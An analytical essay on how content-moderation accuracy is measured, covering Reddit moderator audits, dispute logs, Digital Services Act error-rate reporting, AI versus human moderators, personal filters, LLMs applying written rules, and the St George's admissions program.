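Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, asked four of that community's 19 moderators to review 134 old comments, two moderators per comment. The paper gives their disagreement rate as 14% in its results and 16% in its discussion, and the later Venire paper cites it as 16% in one place and 13% in another. Neither paper explains the difference, which amounts to about four comments and is smaller than the sample's margin of error of about six percentage points. None of these figures estimates disagreement in the ordinary queue, because the researchers picked comments to cover many situations, including removals that no reader had asked for.

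Both audits also compared the moderators' answers with what had actually happened to the comments. On r/ChangeMyView, ordinary users judged the same comments too.

| Who judged | Disagreed with each other | Disagreed with the decision actually taken |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators, audit by Lucas and colleagues | 23% | 28% |
| Moderators, r/ChangeMyView | 14% | 26% |
| Users, r/ChangeMyView | 28% | 30% |

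(The Venire paper seems to have swapped the sample sizes behind the 28% and 26% for moderators, but the original confirms the 26%.)

On almost one in five of the r/ChangeMyView comments, two moderators working separately both contradicted the team's real decision. The moderators split on 14% of comments, and in each split exactly one of them contradicted the real decision, so splits account for only 7 of the 26 percentage points of disagreement with the real decisions. The other 19 points must come from comments on which both moderators contradicted the decision.

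That doesn't show the team was wrong. The original moderator may have checked the user's history, while the survey showed only the comment, the comment it replied to and the opening post. The survey also asked which rule a comment broke, whereas the log records whether somebody removed it. Rule 4 covers the "deltas" that users award to people who change their minds, and moderators usually give a warning before removing a comment under it. But the original moderator may also have been tired or in a hurry.

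Whatever the reason, the log is a doubtful answer key. The moderators themselves matched it on no more than 74% of these comments, and ordinary users matched it on 70%, so a model that scored 74% would look mediocre despite doing at least as well as the moderators.

Moderators agree much less when the question is broader than whether a comment breaks a rule. For *PerspectiveMod* (2025), Vecchi, Falk and colleagues asked five people with professional or research experience of moderation whether each of 225 comments needed any intervention, such as help in making an argument clearer. Their kappa was 0.055. The experts wanted to intervene on fewer than 30% of comments. If each had chosen exactly 30%, that kappa would mean two experts agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 58% by chance. The researchers recruited partly from r/ChangeMyView's moderators, so the better agreement in the 2023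 audit may be partly due to having specific rules to apply.

### Disputes in the moderation log

Audits like these are small because moderators have little time to spare. *The Gray Area* instead looked for disagreements in five years of logs from 24 Reddit communities, which contained 4.3 million approvals and removals. It counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators had taken opposing actions on it.

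By that definition, the paper reports that about one case in seven was disputed. That figure is 578,251 divided by the number of logged actions, but each disputed comment needs at least two actions. If the 578,251 are also actions, moderators disputed at most 8% of the 3.7 million comments. The log also omits disagreements that nobody noticed.

Many of the moderators in these disputes were programs such as AutoModerator. The paper is inconsistent about how many, reporting that 46% of disputed actions belong to cases involving a bot, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person. Usually, a bot removed something and a person restored it. One filter for racist language removed a comment by someone who jokingly called themself a "europoor". Another filter, meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the filter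 matched the letters "tren".

The second removal was a mistake by any reasonable standard, and nobody needs to observe an outcome to know it. The paper has some statistical evidence that such cases are comparatively clear. It measures how much a comment's text helps a trained model predict the final decision:

log₂(probability of the right label after reading the text) − log₂(probability without reading it).

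The result is 0.68 if reading the text raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and −0.32 if reading it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4. Disputes involving a bot scored higher than cases that people had handled without a dispute, while disputes between people scored lower. A high reversal rate may therefore reflect plain errors when the decisions come from a keyword filter, and a disputed rule when they come from human moderators.

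*The Gray Area* treats the last action on each comment as ground truth because it is the decision that took effect. When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average. The researchers infer that experts were correcting less experienced colleagues. Another possible explanation is that longer-serving moderators feel freer to overrule people. A gap of 51 days is also small in a dataset that includes moderators who joined as early as 2012.

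### What a reversal rate measures

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires companies' transparency reports to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools. The article doesn't specify what a decision must match to count as accurate. Platforms must also report how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse a decision as a result, so it is tempting to use the reversal rate as a measure of error.

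Suppose a platform automatically removes 10,000 posts, and a second reviewer who checked them all would restore 1,000. But only 400 authors appeal, and the reviewer restores 200 of their posts.

| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of appeals that succeed | 200 / 400 | 50% |
| Share of removals reversed on appeal | 200 / 10,000 | 2% |
| Share of removals that a full second review would reverse | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% |

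All three numbers describe the same decisions. If the platform made its appeal form harder to find and appeals halved, the second figure would probably fall to about 1%, although the moderation would be no better.

Appeals are a poor sample because people choose whether to contest a removal. In a survey of Reddit users that Koshy and colleagues cite, 60% of those whose posts moderators had recently removed thought the decision unfair. Some of them would appeal, while others would do nothing, delete their accounts or post the same thing again. Posts that the platform wrongly left up are even less likely to appear in appeal figures, since the author has no reason to complain and the people who saw the post may not have reported it.

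Even the 10% is only the rate at which a second person disagrees with the first decision. That disagreement is excellent evidence of a mistake in the case of the "entrenched" comment, but it may reflect a different threshold in the case of a remark about a typical Marxist. A platform could get a more useful figure by taking a random sample of removed and surviving posts and asking several reviewers to judge each one without seeing the original decision. It could then publish how often the reviewers unanimously rejected the decision and how often they disagreed among themselves.

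Article 21 of the Act also lets users in the EU take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. This outside review is valuable, although the body's decision isn't binding. As a measure of accuracy, it has the same weakness as an internal appeal, because it covers only cases that somebody contested.

### Users, an AI system and paid moderators

A platform that compares its AI with professional moderators is treating the moderators' judgement as the standard. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared three possible judges on ten real comments from the news site AOL. The judges were an AI system run by OpenWeb (the company that provides AOL's comment sections), OpenWeb's paid moderators, and 863 registered users. The comments covered violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and doxxing (publishing someone's private information).

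The users would have left a comment up in 66% of their decisions. The AI system favoured publishing seven of the ten comments, and the professionals favoured publishing five.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Users and the AI system | 65% | 0.19 |
| Users and the professionals | 54% | 0.09 |
| The AI system and the professionals | 60% | 0.20 |
| Users and a program that publishes everything | 66% | 0 |

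Barnoy concludes that users' decisions were closer to the AI system's than to the professionals'. The totals support this, but the last row, derived from the users' own answers, shows that it may mean little. A program that published all ten comments would have agreed with users slightly more often than the AI system did. That program's kappa would be zero, so the AI system did show some ability to tell which comments users tolerated less. But much of its agreement with users came from both being lenient. Users were so divided that no single set of answers could have matched more than 67% of their decisions.

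The comparison also treats two different decisions as the same. When the AI system "held" a comment, it asked a person to approve it before publication. It also sent the comments it published to a person for checking. If a moderator approves a held comment, the study records a disagreement, even though the system may have done what OpenWeb wanted. A fairer test of the AI would measure whether it sent the right comments to people before publication.

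Barnoy argues that no group should serve as the gold standard. Professionals have to apply OpenWeb's rules and consider legal and reputational risks, while users can tell a publisher what its readers will tolerate. That seems sensible, but ten comments are too few to establish how the groups differ in general. Each category had only two comments, and in the violence category, users would have kept one 82% of the time and the other 51%. Users also saw the comments without the surrounding conversation. OpenWeb ran the survey and paid some of the research expenses.

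In 35% of their decisions to keep a comment, users said it was toxic but not bad enough to remove. These users may differ from the professionals only in their threshold for removal, in which case retraining a model to recognise insults better wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a prototype that gives each user the final say over what they see. PRISM keeps a profile of the user's tolerance for ten kinds of harm, such as insults and threats of violence. One language model chooses up to three others to analyse a comment from different angles, and another combines their answers into a decision to hide or show it. When the user flags something, the system lowers the relevant thresholds.

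The researchers tested PRISM on ratings by 100 people, counting an answer as correct if it matched the label given by the person it was meant for. PRISM's macro F1 score was 81.5, compared with 61.8 for a filter that used one threshold for everyone. A simpler personal filter, with a single call to the same language model, scored 74.5, so personalisation accounted for more of the gain than PRISM's team of models did.

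PRISM caught 750 of the 752 comments that people had considered hateful, but it also hid 311 of the 950 they had considered acceptable. Gajewska and colleagues describe this as occasional over-filtering. Losing about a third of acceptable comments would probably annoy most users, and since the standard makes each user the authority, that should count as a serious fault.

The main test may also overstate the system's performance, because some of the test ratings had probably been used to build the profiles. The test used 1,702 ratings, about 17 per person, and the researchers had chosen people who had supplied only 10 to 25 ratings in all. In a separate test on ratings held back from the profiles, personal filters still beat the shared one after as few as two ratings per person. The advantage of personal filters therefore looks real, though its size is uncertain.

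A personal filter can't determine what a platform should remove for everyone, so somebody still has to write and interpret shared rules. Gajewska and colleagues want the platform to keep enforcing basic safety standards, and suggest that users could subscribe to filter profiles written by organisations they trust.

### Giving a model the written policy

A large language model can apply a community's rules without being trained on the community's past decisions. *The Gray Area* tested six models this way. Each model received the community's name, description and rules along with one comment, and had to approve or remove the comment. The test set contained 24,000 cases, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of final approvals and removals.

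The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro F1 score of 0.61 on cases that people had handled without a dispute and 0.59 on disputes involving a bot. It scored about 0.51 on disputes between people, which is roughly chance. The researchers conclude that models struggle to adjudicate disputed cases and that experienced people should oversee them.

The low scores don't show that the models misread the rules. Almost 40% of the comments in the full log were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review, and a model given only one comment doesn't have that information. The models, which included GPT-5 Mini, were smaller or older than today's best. A stronger model might interpret the rules better but would lack the same information. When two people have taken opposite actions on a comment, any answer agrees with one and contradicts the other, and only the answer that matches the last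 action earns the point.

If the aim is to apply a written policy, it may be better to check whether the policy can justify the model's decision. Reviewers would see the comment, the relevant rule, and the model's decision and reasons, but not what the moderators did. They would accept a decision if the rule and the facts supported it, and they might accept either decision on a borderline comment.

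This can change which model looks better. Suppose the policy clearly settles 80 of 100 comments and could justify either decision on the other 20. The log records the correct decision in all 80 clear cases.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear comments decided correctly | 76 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Borderline comments that match the log | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Agreement with the log | 86% | 88% |
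| Decisions that the policy can justify | 96% | 90% |

Model B agrees with the moderators more often because it has learned how they tend to decide borderline comments, so a moderator who wants to predict colleagues' votes should prefer it. Model A makes fewer decisions that clearly contradict the written rules, which makes it the better choice for a platform that promises users to enforce its written policy.

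People also seem to accept more decisions when they judge them in this way. Koshy and colleagues cite research on the discussion site Slashdot in which moderators reviewed one another's decisions and called 92% of them fair. In the Reddit audits, two moderators who judged comments separately agreed on only 77% to 87% of them. The comparison is loose because the sites and comments were different, but a moderator can easily consider a removal fair even if they would have kept the comment. Seeing the decision first may also make reviewers too willing to accept it.

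The main objection is that people disagree about what a policy means, so they will also disagree about what it can justify. The r/ChangeMyView survey partly supports this. The 798 users surveyed mostly liked the rules, rating four of the five above 4 out of 5 on average. Yet the correlation between their opinions on particular comments and the moderators' decisions was only 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule. After reading the rules, users said that a rule applied to many more comments. This generally brought them closer to the moderators' overall removal rate, but the correlations with the moderators' decisions hardly improved.

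Koshy and colleagues suggest that the rules may not have a single clear interpretation. But users saw only the short versions in the community's sidebar, and showing them the moderators' detailed guidelines might have produced more agreement.

Vague policies also make it easy for a model to score well. A rule against "unhelpful" comments could justify removing almost anything, so a model applying it would rarely make an indefensible decision. The model could also remove one person's comment and keep a nearly identical one by somebody else, and reviewers who saw the cases separately might accept both decisions.

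Developers could expose both problems by reporting the share of comments for which reviewers would accept either decision and how often the model treats near-identical comments differently. If reviewers would accept either decision on 60% of comments, the policy leaves most decisions open, and the model's high score is due more to the policy than to the model. Developers should also report how often reviewers disagree about whether a decision is justified, since a panel that splits on half the cases can't supply a reliable score.

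### St George's Hospital Medical School

A model can closely match the people it copies and still make unlawful decisions. In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London developed a computer program for the first screening of its applicants. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), explains that the program's author studied how staff chose whom to interview and adjusted the program to imitate them. By 1979 its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's.

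Two of the school's lecturers took their concerns to the Commission for Racial Equality, which reported in 1988 that the school had discriminated by race and sex. The program gave women and people with non-European names lower scores for reasons unrelated to their academic records. These lower scores may have kept as many as 60 applicants a year from getting an interview.

The program was a success when measured by agreement with the panel's past decisions, because it reproduced the panel's gradings, including the prejudice in them. Testing it on more of the panel's decisions would have supported the same conclusion, and asking more members of the panel might have done so too.

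As with jailed defendants, nobody could observe how the rejected applicants would have done. The commission could still find discrimination because the law already set a standard for both the panel and the program: an applicant's race or sex should not reduce their chance of an interview.

The program made the discrimination easier to prove because its scoring was written down. Lowry and Macpherson note that St George's took a larger proportion of students with non-European names than most London medical schools did. Selectors elsewhere may have been equally or more biased without leaving a formula to inspect.

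An investigator can test a program like this by entering the same application under two different names. If the score changes, something is wrong, even if nobody knows which applicants would make the best doctors. A platform could likewise show a classifier or a moderator the same comment under different usernames. The results are harder to interpret if words within the comment are changed, because "typical Marxist" and "typical conservative" may not be equally insulting to the recipient.
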